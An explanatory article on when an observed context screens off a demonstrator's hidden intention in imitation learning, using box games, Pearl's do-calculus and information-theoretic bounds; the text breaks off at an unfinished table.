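# Causal sufficiency and screening off in imitation learning: when an observed context makes a hidden intention irrelevant

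## Why would a demonstrator's hidden intention matter to a learner that only copies actions?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, the learner, trains on recorded examples of a demonstrator's behaviour and then acts by itself. The demonstrator may be a person or another machine. Engineers use this approach when a behaviour is easier to show than to describe. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning for robots, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

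The simplest method is behaviour cloning. The engineer collects pairs of situations and the actions the demonstrator took in them, then trains a model by supervised learning to predict the action from the situation. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the demonstrated actions. In use, the system feeds its current situation into the model and carries out the action the model outputs. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes imitation as a core component in training vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It also describes training a fast neural network to copy a control program that works well but takes too long to compute.

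Behaviour cloning learns to reproduce actions without using any information about the demonstrator's reasons. Those reasons still matter because demonstrators often act on something that was not recorded, and that same factor often affects how the action turns out.

### Four variables and a graph

C is the context, which is everything the learner observes before it acts. X is the action, and Y is the outcome that follows. The hidden intention, θ (theta), is whatever informs the demonstrator's choice but is missing from the record.

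In a self-published technical note that he marks as under construction, Ortega (2024), in *How to translate third-person into first-person?*, sets out how these variables depend on one another. He uses a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. In his simplest case there are three arrows:

θ → X, θ → Y, X → Y

The demonstrator chooses the action X based on the hidden intention θ, and the outcome Y depends on both X and θ. If the context varies between occasions, it can also directly affect X and Y.

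A variable that influences both the action and the outcome is a confounder. It makes the recorded association between them stronger or weaker than the action's effect alone would. A confounder can be visible to the demonstrator but hidden from the learner. If the demonstrator reads a gauge that the recording leaves out, the reading becomes an unobserved confounder for the learner, as *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) points out.

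Recorded demonstrations can contain confounders other than hidden intentions. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes confounders that the demonstrator can see, which amount to privileged information, from those that nobody sees, which act as noise on the recorded actions. A stocking error in a warehouse is an example of the second kind, since it changes both the recorded order and the day's profit without the manager intending it. The letter θ stands only for what the demonstrator acts on.

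### Seeing an action and taking it

Suppose the learner has a long record of demonstrations. The conditional probability of outcome y given action x, written P(y | x), is the share of occasions with action x on which y followed. This is the right quantity for a spectator who has just seen the demonstrator do x and wants to predict what comes next.

A learner about to act needs a different quantity, the probability of y if the learner itself does x. In notation devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(x) means that something outside the system sets the action to x and cuts it off from the causes that normally determine it. *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) defines this operation on a set of equations, one for each variable. The operation replaces the equation that determines X with X = x and leaves every other equation unchanged. In the graph, this removes the arrow from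 θ to X and keeps the two arrows into Y.

The formulas for the two probabilities in the three-arrow graph look almost the same. The symbol Σ with the subscript θ means "sum over all values of θ".

P(y | x) = Σ_θ P(y | x, θ) × P(θ | x)

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_θ P(y | x, θ) × P(θ)

A spectator and a learner both calculate the probability of y by averaging the chance of y given action x and hidden intention θ, but they weight the values of θ differently. The spectator uses P(θ | x), because the demonstrator chose x based on θ and seeing x therefore gives information about θ. A learner that picks x without access to θ gains no information about θ from its own choice, so its weights remain P(θ).

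Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish "seeing" from "doing". They treat a learner taking over as an intervention in Pearl's sense, in which its decision rule replaces the demonstrator's and everything else works as before. Their medical example shows how misleading seeing can be as a guide to doing. Physicians in a clinic give one treatment to the oldest patients and another to everyone else, and old patients recover less often whichever they take. A learner that has no access to ages, because of privacy rules, finds that the treatment for the old has the worse recovery rate in the record, although it is the better treatment. Bareinboim and colleagues also warn that a learner that only reproduces how often the physician prescribes each treatment can do worse than the physician, because the frequencies can match perfectly while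 the treatments go to the wrong patients.

### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a report from the AI company DeepMind, gives the smallest complete example. One of two closed boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog, and the aim is to open the box with the prize. Here θ is the arrangement. If θ = 1, the prize is in box 1, and if θ = 2, it is in box 2. Each arrangement has probability 1/2. Somebody tells the demonstrator the arrangement before every turn, and the demonstrator always opens the box with the prize. The record contains the box opened (X) and what was inside (Y), but not the arrangement. The context C is two closed boxes on every turn, so it can be left out of the formulas for now.

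Take the spectator first, who has just seen the demonstrator open box 1. How often does that happen?

P(X = 1) = P(θ = 1) × P(X = 1 | θ = 1) + P(θ = 2) × P(X = 1 | θ = 2)

P(X = 1) = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the probability that the prize is in box 1:

P(θ = 1 | X = 1) = P(θ = 1) × P(X = 1 | θ = 1) / P(X = 1)

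P(θ = 1 | X = 1) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2) = 1

The demonstrator's choice has given the arrangement away. The probability of a prize follows:

P(prize | X = 1) = P(prize | X = 1, θ = 1) × P(θ = 1 | X = 1) + P(prize | X = 1, θ = 2) × P(θ = 2 | X = 1)

P(prize | X = 1) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

By symmetry, the same holds for box 2, so P(prize | X) = 1. This is correct for the demonstrator, who always finds the prize.

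Now the learner takes over, and nobody tells it the arrangement. Behaviour cloning has taught it that the demonstrator opens each box half the time, so it opens one at random. Suppose that it opens box 1. Its choice had no connection with the arrangement, and the probability of each arrangement stays where it was:

P(θ = 1 | do(X = 1)) = P(θ = 1) = 1/2

P(prize | do(X = 1)) = P(prize | X = 1, θ = 1) × P(θ = 1) + P(prize | X = 1, θ = 2) × P(θ = 2)

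P(prize | do(X = 1)) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

The learner copies the demonstrator's choices as faithfully as the record allows, yet finds a frog half the time. Ortega's later note expresses the whole difference between the demonstrator and the learner as one factor, R(x, θ) = P(x, θ) / (P(x) × P(θ)), which measures how strongly the action and the hidden intention are associated. In the box example, R is 2 when the demonstrator's choice matches the arrangement and 0 when it does not. For a learner that chooses without knowing the arrangement, R is always 1.

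Without information about what is in the closed boxes, no one could expect to win more than half the prizes, so better copying would not recover the missed ones. The learner's prediction error is more avoidable. If it uses the record's P(prize | X) to predict the result of its own action, it will predict a prize with certainty whichever box it picks. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. The learner treats its own action as evidence of where the prize is, even though the action did not depend on the prize's location. If looking inside before choosing were possible for a small fee, a learner that correctly put its chance of a prize at 1/2 might well pay, but one that predicted a prize with certainty would have no reason to. The error can also compound over many steps, since each deluded action becomes part of the history the learner uses to pick the next one.

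A longer record would not help, because P(prize | X) is exactly 1 after a million turns, as it was after ten. The problem also doesn't depend on a flawless demonstrator. Ortega and colleagues note that it also arises when choices and outcomes are partly random. For example, if the demonstrator opens the right box on only eight turns out of ten, P(prize | X) falls to 0.8, while P(prize | do(X)) stays at 1/2.

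The effect of opening a box at random depends on the direction of the arrow between θ and X. Ortega and colleagues consider the same game with that arrow reversed, so that the choice of box determines where the prize is, as if a stagehand slipped it into whichever box the player opens. The joint distribution of θ, X and Y is unchanged, yet opening a box at random now wins the prize every time. Pearl states the general principle that a probability distribution contains no information about how it would change if outside conditions changed. That information has to come from causal assumptions.

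### The same game with the arrangement in view

Replace the lids with glass, so that the learner also sees where the prize is before it acts. The arrangement has now moved into the context, and C = θ. Suppose that the prize is in box 1 and compare the two probabilities again:

P(prize | X = 1, C = 1) = 1

P(prize | do(X = 1), C = 1) = 1

The gap is gone because the arrangement is already known. The demonstrator's choice gives no further information about it, so the weights on θ are the same for a spectator and for a learner that acts. The two probabilities also agree for the wrong box, where both are 0. A perfect demonstrator never opens that box, but the demonstrator who errs on two turns in ten does, so its record contains such cases. A learner that copies P(X | C), the demonstrator's choice given the context, now finds as many prizes as the demonstrator and predicts its own results correctly.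 In causal inference terms, C screens off θ, meaning that once C is known, θ no longer links the action to the outcome.

Most work on imitation learning describes such tasks as decision processes. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of step-by-step choice in which an agent sees the state of the world, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), its defining property is that once the current state and action are known, earlier history adds nothing to the prediction of the next state and reward.

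In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives only an observation that depends on the state. It can keep a belief, which is a probability for every possible state, computed from its past observations and actions. *Deploying Physically and Epistemically Compliant Agents* (2026) gives the rule for updating this belief. After each action, the agent works out which states the world may have moved to, then weights each one by how well it fits the new observation.

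With glass lids, the box game is a single-step MDP whose state is the arrangement. With closed lids, it is still an MDP for the demonstrator, who has been told the arrangement, but it is a POMDP for the learner, who assigns probability 1/2 to each arrangement. An engineer therefore can't conclude that a task is an MDP for the learner just because the demonstrator could see the state.

### What the demonstrator knows and what the demonstrator wants

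Ortega's θ includes both the features of the world that the demonstrator takes into account and the demonstrator's preferences. In the prize-or-frog game, only the knowledge is private, since everyone, including the engineer who builds the learner, can assume that the demonstrator wants the prize. Distinguishing private knowledge from private preference is useful because they affect the two probabilities differently.

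Change the game so that only the preference is private. Box 1 always holds a mug and box 2 always holds a pen, and the labels say so. On half the turns the demonstrator wants a mug and on the other half a pen, and the record does not include which. The demonstrator who opens box 1 gets a mug with probability 1, and so does a learner that opens box 1 for no reason at all:

P(mug | X = 1) = P(mug | do(X = 1)) = 1

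The hidden preference θ drives the action but does not harm the prediction. It affects the outcome Y only through the choice of box, so there is no arrow from θ to Y and θ is not a confounder. Pearl derives the general result that P(y | x) and P(y | do(x)) are equal when the hidden causes of the action are independent of everything else that affects the outcome.

The learner here doesn't know which object to fetch, so if it has to serve a particular person on a particular turn, it will bring the wrong one half the time. Whether the preference matters also depends on how Y is defined. If Y records whether the demonstrator was satisfied, instead of which object came out, the preference has its own arrow into Y. The probability of satisfaction is then 1 when the demonstrator chooses and 1/2 when the learner does, as in the prize and frog example. Ortega's note defines Y as the environment's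 response and assumes that the learner has no access to the demonstrator's reward, which keeps the question of how the environment responds separate from whether the demonstrator is satisfied.

The remedies differ too. A learner that lacks private knowledge can in principle get it from the world by looking into a box or opening one, but it can't find out whether somebody wants a mug by inspecting the boxes.

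A demonstrator often has both private knowledge and a preference, and the preference determines how much the knowledge distorts the record. Suppose that the mug and the pen change places at random, that only the demonstrator knows where they are, and that the demonstrator wants the mug on nine turns out of ten, regardless of the arrangement. In the record, P(mug | X = 1) = 0.9, but a learner that opens box 1 without knowing the arrangement finds the mug with probability 1/2. If the demonstrator instead wants each object equally often, P(mug | X = 1) is also 1/2, so the record shows no gap even though the demonstrator knew the arrangement on every turn and always opened the right box.

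## When does the context make the hidden intention irrelevant?

With glass lids, the spectator's prediction and the learner's agreed because the context contained the whole arrangement. Most contexts contain less. In general, a learner can use the record to predict the results of its own actions when

P(Y | X, C) = P(Y | do(X), C)

The left side is the spectator's prediction, and the right side is what happens when the learner acts in the same context. Ortega states this equation for cases where there is no confounder or where the hidden intention θ is a deterministic function of the observed context C. He writes that watching a demonstration is then like acting oneself, and C screens off θ.

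### From Reichenbach to Pearl

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach introduced the idea of screening off in *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) explains it with one of his examples. The leading man and leading lady of a touring theatre troupe tend to fall ill on the same night because they eat at the same restaurants. Suppose that they eat tainted food on one night in ten, and that each falls ill with probability 0.8 after tainted food and 0.1 otherwise. Both are then ill on 7.3% of nights, compared with 2.9% if their illnesses were equally frequent but unrelated. On nights with tainted food, both are ill 64% of the time, which is 0.8 × 0.8, the rate expected for two unrelated events. The food screens off one illness from the other because, for someone who knows whether the food was tainted,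 the leading man's illness is no further evidence about the leading lady's.

Reichenbach's principle concerns two events of which neither causes the other. In imitation learning the action does affect the outcome, so a good context should leave X and Y dependent and remove only the part of the dependence that runs through θ. Separating the two parts takes a causal graph. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, gives three rules for turning expressions that contain do(x) into ordinary conditional probabilities, a system known as the do-calculus. His second rule, which he calls action/observation exchange, covers this case. For a single action and a context it becomes:

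P(y | do(x), c) = P(y | x, c) if X and Y are independent given C in the graph without the arrows that leave X

Deleting the arrows that leave X removes the action's own effect. Any association that remains between X and Y must come through a back-door path, one that starts with an arrow pointing into X, such as X ← θ → Y. If conditioning on C removes this remaining association, then observing X and setting X give the same prediction of Y in that context. The context blocks the back-door path through θ when the lids are glass, but not when the lids are closed.

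*The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) reports that two proofs from 2006 showed Pearl's three rules are enough to derive every causal effect that can be computed from a graph and a record, which Pearl did not know in 1995. If the rules cannot remove the do from an expression, no other method can compute it from the graph and the record alone. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a complete graphical test for the related question of when a learner can imitate a demonstrator whose sensory inputs differ from its own.

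### One ratio separates the two predictions

Adding the context to the formulas for the three-arrow graph gives:

P(y | x, c) = Σ_θ P(y | x, θ, c) × P(θ | x, c)

P(y | do(x), c) = Σ_θ P(y | x, θ, c) × P(θ | c)

As before, only the weights on θ differ, and their ratio is

R(x, θ | c) = P(θ | x, c) / P(θ | c) = P(x | θ, c) / P(x | c)

This is Ortega's factor R, the coupling term, computed within a single context. The second form follows from Bayes' rule and is often easier to think about. The lecture notes *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) derive the same ratio without a context. They explain that the conditional probability gives extra weight to a hidden state if the action is more probable in that state than overall.

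If R is 1 for every θ, the two predictions agree. The equation needs less than that, though. Since the weights P(θ | x, c) add up to 1, the average of R under P(θ | c) is always 1. Subtracting the second line from the first then gives

P(y | x, c) − P(y | do(x), c) = Cov_θ( P(y | x, θ, c), R(x, θ | c) )

Here Cov_θ is the covariance under P(θ | c), which is positive if the two quantities tend to be high for the same values of θ. The chance of y in the record is therefore too high if the demonstrator tends to choose x when x leads to y. With closed lids, box 1 yields a prize with probability 1 in one arrangement, where R is 2, and with probability 0 in the other, where R is 0. The average of the products is 1 and the product of the averages is 1/2, so the covariance is 1/2. This equals the difference between the probability of a prize in the record, which is 1, and the learner's probability,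 which is 1/2.

### What the two formulas presuppose

The context has to precede the action. The second formula uses the weights P(θ | c) because the learner's choice adds nothing to what c reveals about θ. This would no longer hold if C included a croak from the opened box. A croak from box 1 reveals that the prize is in box 2, even if the learner chose box 1 at random, so P(θ | c) would be the wrong set of weights. The learner also couldn't use such a context, since it has to choose before it hears the croak.

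C and θ together also have to contain every common cause of the action and the outcome. If two events have two separate common causes, they usually stay correlated after conditioning on only one of those causes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes in discussing Reichenbach's principle. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) allows for hidden variables that the demonstrator observes and others that nobody observes, and it treats several earlier formulations as special cases without the second kind. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) uses this simpler structure, in which the demonstrator sees a variable θ that the learner doesn't, θ stays constant throughout each demonstration, and no other hidden variable links states and actions. In the warehouse from the previous section, by contrast, a stocking error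 would distort the record even if the context contained everything the manager knew.

The formulas also assume that the distribution of θ given the context stays the same when the learner takes over. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that if the distribution of the hidden variable can shift arbitrarily, and that variable does not affect how the state changes, the demonstrations cannot rule out a catastrophic policy.

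Finally, P(y | x, c) is defined only for actions that the demonstrator sometimes takes in context c. The lecture notes list this requirement, called positivity, among the conditions for estimating effects by ordinary regression. It barely restricts a learner that copies the demonstrator, because that learner takes only actions the demonstrator took in the same context. A learner that tries a new action has no recorded outcomes for it in that context.

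### Three sufficient conditions

The covariance is zero if θ cannot vary within a context, if R does not vary with θ, or if the chance of the outcome does not vary with θ. An engineer can check each condition against what they know about the task.

The first case, which Ortega names, is θ = f(C) for some function f. In context c, only the value f(c) has positive probability, whether or not one has seen the action, so both sums reduce to the same single term, P(y | x, f(c), c). The function may be as simple as looking through a glass lid or far more complicated. Ortega and colleagues mention domains in which the observation is so rich that it implicitly contains the identity of the task, which limits the harm from self-delusion. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* gives an upper bound on the gap between the demonstrator's performance and the learner's.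 The same bound applies when the demonstrator sees nothing that the learner lacks and when the history determines everything extra that the demonstrator sees. However, the context may have to be very rich for such a function to exist.

The equation also holds if the action does not depend on θ given C. Then P(x | θ, c) = P(x | c), and R is 1 for every θ. For example, a demonstrator may know where the prize is but have to open the box marked on a card that the learner can also see. Randomised trials create this condition deliberately. The researchers assign treatments by chance, so a patient's health cannot influence the assignment and, according to the lecture notes, the researchers don't need to record it. The dependence returns, according to the same notes, if a doctor unconsciously gives older people the vaccine less often.

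The remaining condition is that the outcome does not depend on θ given C and X. P(y | x, θ, c) is then the same for every θ, so it moves outside both sums, and the weights left inside add up to 1. R can take any values. The labelled boxes with a mug and a pen satisfy this condition, because the demonstrator's wish determines which box opens but does not affect what is inside. The 2021 paper on covariate shift similarly finds that imitation is easy, even under a shift, if the reward does not depend on the hidden variable.

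The outcome condition has to hold for every combination of action and intention that the learner could bring about, including combinations that the demonstrator avoids. This makes it easy to misjudge from data. In the closed-lid game, the arrangement matters a great deal to anyone who opens the wrong box, but a perfect demonstrator always finds the prize, so the record contains no such turn. Even if an engineer later obtained the arrangement for every turn, no statistical test would find that the outcome depends on it once the action is known, because the outcome never varies.

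If θ is a function of C, the action condition and the outcome condition both hold. θ then has only one possible value given the context, so neither the action nor the outcome can vary with it. Either condition can also hold when θ is not a function of C. With labelled boxes, the outcome condition holds although nobody could guess from the labels whether the demonstrator wants a mug. With the card, the action condition holds even if the card has no connection with the arrangement.

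### Effects that cancel

The equation can hold when all three conditions fail. In the earlier game, the mug and the pen change places at random, and the demonstrator knows where they are and wants each object equally often. The hidden intention has two parts, the arrangement and the wish, and their four combinations are equally likely.

| Mug is in | Demonstrator wants | R for opening box 1 | Box 1 contains |
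|---|---|---|---|
| box 1 | mug | 2 | mug |
| box 1 | pen | 0 | mug |
| box 2 | mug | 0 | pen |
| box 2 | pen | 2 | pen |

The action and the contents of box 1 both depend on θ. But R averages 1 over the two rows with a mug and 1 over the two rows with a pen, so the covariance is zero. Therefore P(mug | X = 1) = P(mug | do(X = 1)) = 1/2.

Such cases are a reason to define confounding by outcomes instead of by a list of hidden variables, as *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference* (Greenland, Robins and Pearl, 1999) does. On its definition, confounding is present if the comparison group's outcome differs from what the treated group would have experienced without the treatment. Two groups can differ profoundly in characteristics that affect the outcome and still show no confounding. In one of the paper's examples, the same comparison is confounded for five-year survival but not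 for ten-year survival. Likewise, the equation fails in this box game if Y records the demonstrator's satisfaction instead of the object that comes out.

Cancellation is unreliable because the gap returns whenever the two wishes are not equally likely. Pearl's exchange rule never permits the exchange in this game, because the back-door path through θ is open no matter how often the demonstrator wants the mug. An equality that does follow from his rule holds for any probabilities, as long as the graph stays the same.

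### Why a copying learner reproduces the record

Ortega concludes that under the target equation it is safe for a learner to learn the joint distribution P(C, X, Y) and to choose its actions from P(X | C). The proof takes two lines. Write Q for the distribution that results when the learner acts. The learner sees a context c, draws an action x from P(X | c), and the world responds:

Q(c, x, y) = P(c) × P(x | c) × P(y | do(x), c)

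The do belongs there because the learner's draw depends only on c and on its own random numbers, which have no connection with θ. Now replace the last factor using the target equation:

Q(c, x, y) = P(c) × P(x | c) × P(y | x, c) = P(c, x, y)

The learner produces each combination of context, action and outcome with the same frequency as the demonstrator. Conversely, if Q and P agree everywhere, dividing both by P(c) × P(x | c) recovers the target equation for every action the demonstrator takes in context c. A copying learner therefore reproduces the record if and only if the equation holds for those actions.

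The proof does not require the demonstrator to be skilled. If the demonstrator finds the prize on eight turns out of ten, so does the learner. The proof covers one decision at a time and assumes that each context appears as often as it did in the record. In a longer task, earlier actions help determine later contexts, and the equation has to hold at every step.

### A label that is right nine times in ten

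Now the lids are closed again, and a label marks one box as the one with the prize. The label is right 90% of the time. The demonstrator, who still knows the arrangement, ignores the label and always finds the prize. The learner sees only the label, so C is the labeled box.

Suppose that the label is on box 1. The prize is there with probability 0.9, so the demonstrator opens box 1 with probability 0.9 and box 2 with probability 0.1. Every recorded turn ends with a prize:

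P(prize | X = 1, C = 1) = P(prize | X = 2, C = 1) = 1

When the learner acts, the results are different:

P(prize | do(X = 1), C = 1) = 0.9

P(prize | do(X = 2), C = 1) = 0.1

A learner that copies P(X | C) opens box 1 with probability 0.9 and box 2 with probability 0.1. Its chance of a prize is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, lower than the 1.00 predicted from the record.

The coupling term R is much larger when the demonstrator goes against the label. If the demonstrator opens the labelled box, the spectator's weight on the matching arrangement rises from 0.9 to 1, so R is about 1.1. If the demonstrator goes against the label, the weight on the other arrangement rises from 0.1 to 1, so R is 10. The demonstrator goes against the label because it is wrong. The learner does so just as often but at random, usually when the label is right.

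A learner that always opens the labelled box succeeds with probability 0.90, which is better than the faithful copy. In general, if the label is right with probability q, the faithful copy succeeds with probability q² + (1 − q)². It therefore fails with probability 2q(1 − q), which is close to twice the label's error rate when the label is fairly reliable.

| Label is right | Success expected from the record | Learner that copies P(X given C) | Learner that follows the label |
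|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the label is right 50% of the time, it gives no information, and the game is the same as the original one with closed lids. The gap closes smoothly as accuracy rises to 100%, where the label is as informative as the glass. This suggests that a context that almost determines θ should work almost as well as one that fully determines it.

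### A bound on the error

Information theory makes that suggestion precise. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how badly a distribution Q serves as a prediction when the truth is P:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ_y P(y) × ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. *Causal Compression* (2016) gives this definition and its conditional form, which averages the divergence over the values of another variable. We want to bound Δ, the divergence between P(Y | x, c) and P(Y | do(x), c) averaged over the contexts and actions in the record.

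Fix a context c and an action x. Both predictions come from the same process. Draw a value of θ, then draw an outcome from P(y | x, θ, c). The spectator draws θ from P(θ | x, c) and the learner from P(θ | c). The data-processing inequality guarantees that sending two distributions through the same random process cannot increase the divergence between them. To see why, consider the divergence between the two joint distributions of θ and Y. One can split it into the divergence for θ plus the divergence for Y given θ, and the latter is zero because the process is the same. One can also split it into the divergence for Y plus the divergence for θ given Y, which cannot be negative. Therefore:

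D( P(Y | x, c) ‖ P(Y | do(x), c) ) ≤ D( P(θ | x, c) ‖ P(θ | c) )

Averaging the right side over the record gives the mean of ln R(x, θ | c). This is the conditional mutual information I(X; θ | C), the amount that the action reveals about the hidden intention to somebody who already knows the context. It equals H(θ | C) − H(θ | X, C), where the entropy H measures the remaining uncertainty about θ. For a θ with discrete values, entropy is never negative, and the full bound is

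Δ ≤ I(X; θ | C) ≤ H(θ | C)

In the label example, the uncertainty about the arrangement is

H(θ | C) = −0.9 × ln 0.9 − 0.1 × ln 0.1 ≈ 0.325 nats

The demonstrator's choice removes all of it, so I(X; θ | C) is also 0.325. On the left, the divergence is ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.105 when the demonstrator opens the labelled box and ln(1/0.1) ≈ 2.303 otherwise:

Δ = 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 ≈ 0.325 nats

The bound is tight here because, for a given box, the outcome completely reveals the arrangement. If the outcome revealed less about the arrangement, Δ would be smaller. In the example with the labelled mug and pen, the demonstrator's action reveals the wish, so I(X; θ | C) is large, but Δ is zero.

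Nats are hard to interpret, but a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, converts the bound into probabilities. The average error in the probability of any outcome is at most the square root of half the bound. With the 90% label, this limit is 0.40 and the true average error is 0.18. With a 99% label, the limit is 0.17 and the true average error is 0.02. The guarantee is therefore looser, relative to the true error, with the 99% label, where an engineer would most like to use it.

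The average also weights each action by how often the demonstrator chooses it. For the unlabelled box, the prediction from the record is 1 and the true value is 0.1, but this large error adds little to the average because the demonstrator opens that box on only one turn in ten. A learner that uses the record to find the action with the best expected outcome would rate both boxes equally, and could pick the unlabelled one far more often than the demonstrator does.

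Several earlier papers use the same divergence. *Directed information and Pearl's causal calculus* (2011) shows that when the divergence is small, one can reliably infer causal effects from observation alone. *Detecting and Measuring Confounding Using Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2024) uses it to build a measure of confounding, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. *Directed Information* (2026) considers a sequence of inputs and outputs in which earlier outputs can influence later inputs. In this setting, the average gap between conditioning on the inputs and setting them equals the information that flows from outputs back to inputs.

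*Approximate Causal Effect Identification under Weak Confounding* (2023) assumes a limit on the confounder's entropy and derives the range of causal effects compatible with the data. This range is narrower than the data alone would allow if the limit is below a threshold that depends on P(X, Y), and otherwise the same. As with the bound on Δ, someone has to set the limit on θ's entropy from knowledge of the task, because θ is not in the record.

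### Three meanings of "safe"

Ortega's statement that learning the joint distribution is safe combines two guarantees, that the learner correctly predicts the outcomes of its own actions and that it reproduces the demonstrator's statistics. Users may expect a third guarantee, that the system does what the demonstrator wanted on each occasion.

A pure preference separates the third meaning from the other two. In the labelled-box example, if the mug is always in box 1 and the demonstrator wants it on nine turns out of ten, the learner correctly predicts a mug from box 1 and a pen from box 2. Copying P(X | C), it fetches a mug 90% of the time and a pen 10% of the time, so comparing its record with the demonstrator's would show no difference. But the learner fetches the pens on randomly chosen turns, so the object matches the wish with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The calculation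 is the same as in the label example, where the learner's predictions were also wrong.

The joint distribution that includes θ shows when the learner can serve the wish too:

Demonstrator: P(c, θ) × P(x | θ, c) × P(y | x, θ, c)

Learner: P(c, θ) × P(x | c) × P(y | x, θ, c)

The two agree if the action does not depend on θ given C. This holds if the context determines the wish, for example when the demonstrator says "mug" before every turn and the recording includes the word. The learner then satisfies each wish as well as the demonstrator did. If only the outcome condition holds, the learner gets the overall frequencies right but matches actions to wishes no better than the context allows.

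Ortega separately raises the question of whether the wish was a good one. He warns that a learner that acquires behaviour by imitation also acquires new preferences, possibly moral ones, which operate independently of any built-in reward function. He therefore expects the careful selection of demonstrations to become a central concern.

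## Why is it enough that the intention is a function of what is observed?

If θ = f(C), anyone who knows the context could in principle work out the hidden intention. Given C = c, θ equals f(c) with probability 1, and further evidence cannot change a probability of 1. So once the context is known, seeing the demonstrator's action adds no information about θ, however strongly the action depends on θ.

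Of the three sufficient conditions in the previous section, this is the only one that involves neither the action nor the outcome. Checking it requires knowing how θ relates to the context, but not how the demonstrator chooses or how the outcome arises. The condition therefore holds for careless demonstrators as well as skilled ones. The function also doesn't have to be one-to-one. For example, the view through a glass lid is different in daylight and lamplight, but both views reveal the same arrangement.

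### Graph rules for deterministic variables

The standard rule for reading independence off a causal graph, d-separation, misses this case. Geiger, Verma and Pearl, in *d-SEPARATION*, state the rule in terms of trails, which are sequences of arrows that can be followed in either direction. A trail is active if every variable where two arrowheads meet is observed or has an observed descendant, and every other variable along the trail is unobserved. If no active trail connects two variables, they are independent given the observed ones in every distribution that fits the graph. The rule is also complete, meaning that any independence it misses fails in at least one such distribution.

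In a graph where C influences θ, and θ influences both X and Y, Pearl's exchange rule first deletes the arrows that leave X. The trail X ← θ → Y remains, and it is active because θ is unobserved. This is correct given the arrows alone, since the same graph also fits a context that only roughly indicates θ. The arrows don't show that θ = f(C) exactly, so that information has to be added separately when applying the rule.

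Geiger, Verma and Pearl left deterministic variables to a companion paper, published in 1990, that introduced D-separation (with a capital D). Shachter's *Bayes-Ball* gives a readable version. A variable that is a deterministic function of its parents, the variables with arrows into it, is "effectively observed" if every parent is observed or effectively observed. In Shachter's example, two coin flips decide whether a contestant wins a prize, so anybody who has seen both coins knows the result. An effectively observed variable blocks a trail just as an observed one does, unless two arrowheads on the trail meet at that variable. If f is exact and the graph has an arrow from C to θ, the trail X ← θ → Y is therefore blocked.

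This version covers variables that are determined by their parents. With a labelled box, causation usually runs the other way. Somebody looks inside the box and writes the label, so θ causes C and has no parents in the graph. In *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines extend the rule to this case. They list all deterministic relations among the variables, whichever way causation runs, and let every variable that the observed ones determine block a trail. Observing a common effect normally makes its causes dependent, but in one of their examples the effect determines both causes, so once it is observed, learning one cause adds no information about the other. They prove that every independence found with the extended rule holds, but they do not know whether the rule finds all of them.

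Spirtes and colleagues count determinism as one way to violate faithfulness, the assumption that the only independencies in the data are those that follow from the arrows in the causal graph. The cancelling effects in the game with the mug and the pen also violated faithfulness, but an equality that follows from θ = f(C) still holds when the probabilities change, as long as f stays the same.

### Screening off without causal sufficiency

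Ortega calls his condition causal sufficiency, a term that has a stricter meaning in the literature on causal graphs. Spirtes and colleagues call a set of variables causally sufficient for a population if every common cause of two or more of the variables is in the set or has the same value throughout the population.

Ortega's name is apt because of the exception for constants. On every turn where the context was c, θ = f(c), so θ is constant within those turns, and the action and the outcome are causally sufficient by themselves. Whether the whole record of C, X and Y is sufficient depends on the direction of the arrow between C and θ.

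Suppose first that C determines θ causally. For example, one box carries a label, a stagehand puts the prize in the labelled box, and the demonstrator watches the stagehand. We can then replace θ with f(C) in the equations for X and Y. The resulting model has arrows from C to X, from C to Y and from X to Y, and it correctly predicts what happens if somebody changes the label or the choice of box. θ is still an unrecorded cause if every intermediate step counts as a cause, but it is only a step between C and its effects, so the model can omit it without changing these predictions.

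The arrow can also run from θ to C. The prize goes into a random box, and an inspector looks inside and always labels the correct box. The arrangement can be inferred from the label, so C screens off θ as before. However, θ is an unrecorded common cause of the label, the demonstrator's choice and the outcome, so the recorded variables are not causally sufficient.

The two games produce identical records, in which the demonstrator always opens the labelled box and finds the prize. Adding the arrangement to the record would not distinguish them. Spirtes and colleagues prove that two graphs are statistically indistinguishable if they connect the same pairs of variables and arrowheads meet at the same places. Reversing the arrow between C and θ changes neither.

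The difference appears if, after training, somebody puts each label on the box that would otherwise have been unlabeled. In the stagehand's game, they do this before the stagehand reads the label.

| How label and prize come to agree | Learner's prediction for the labelled box | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
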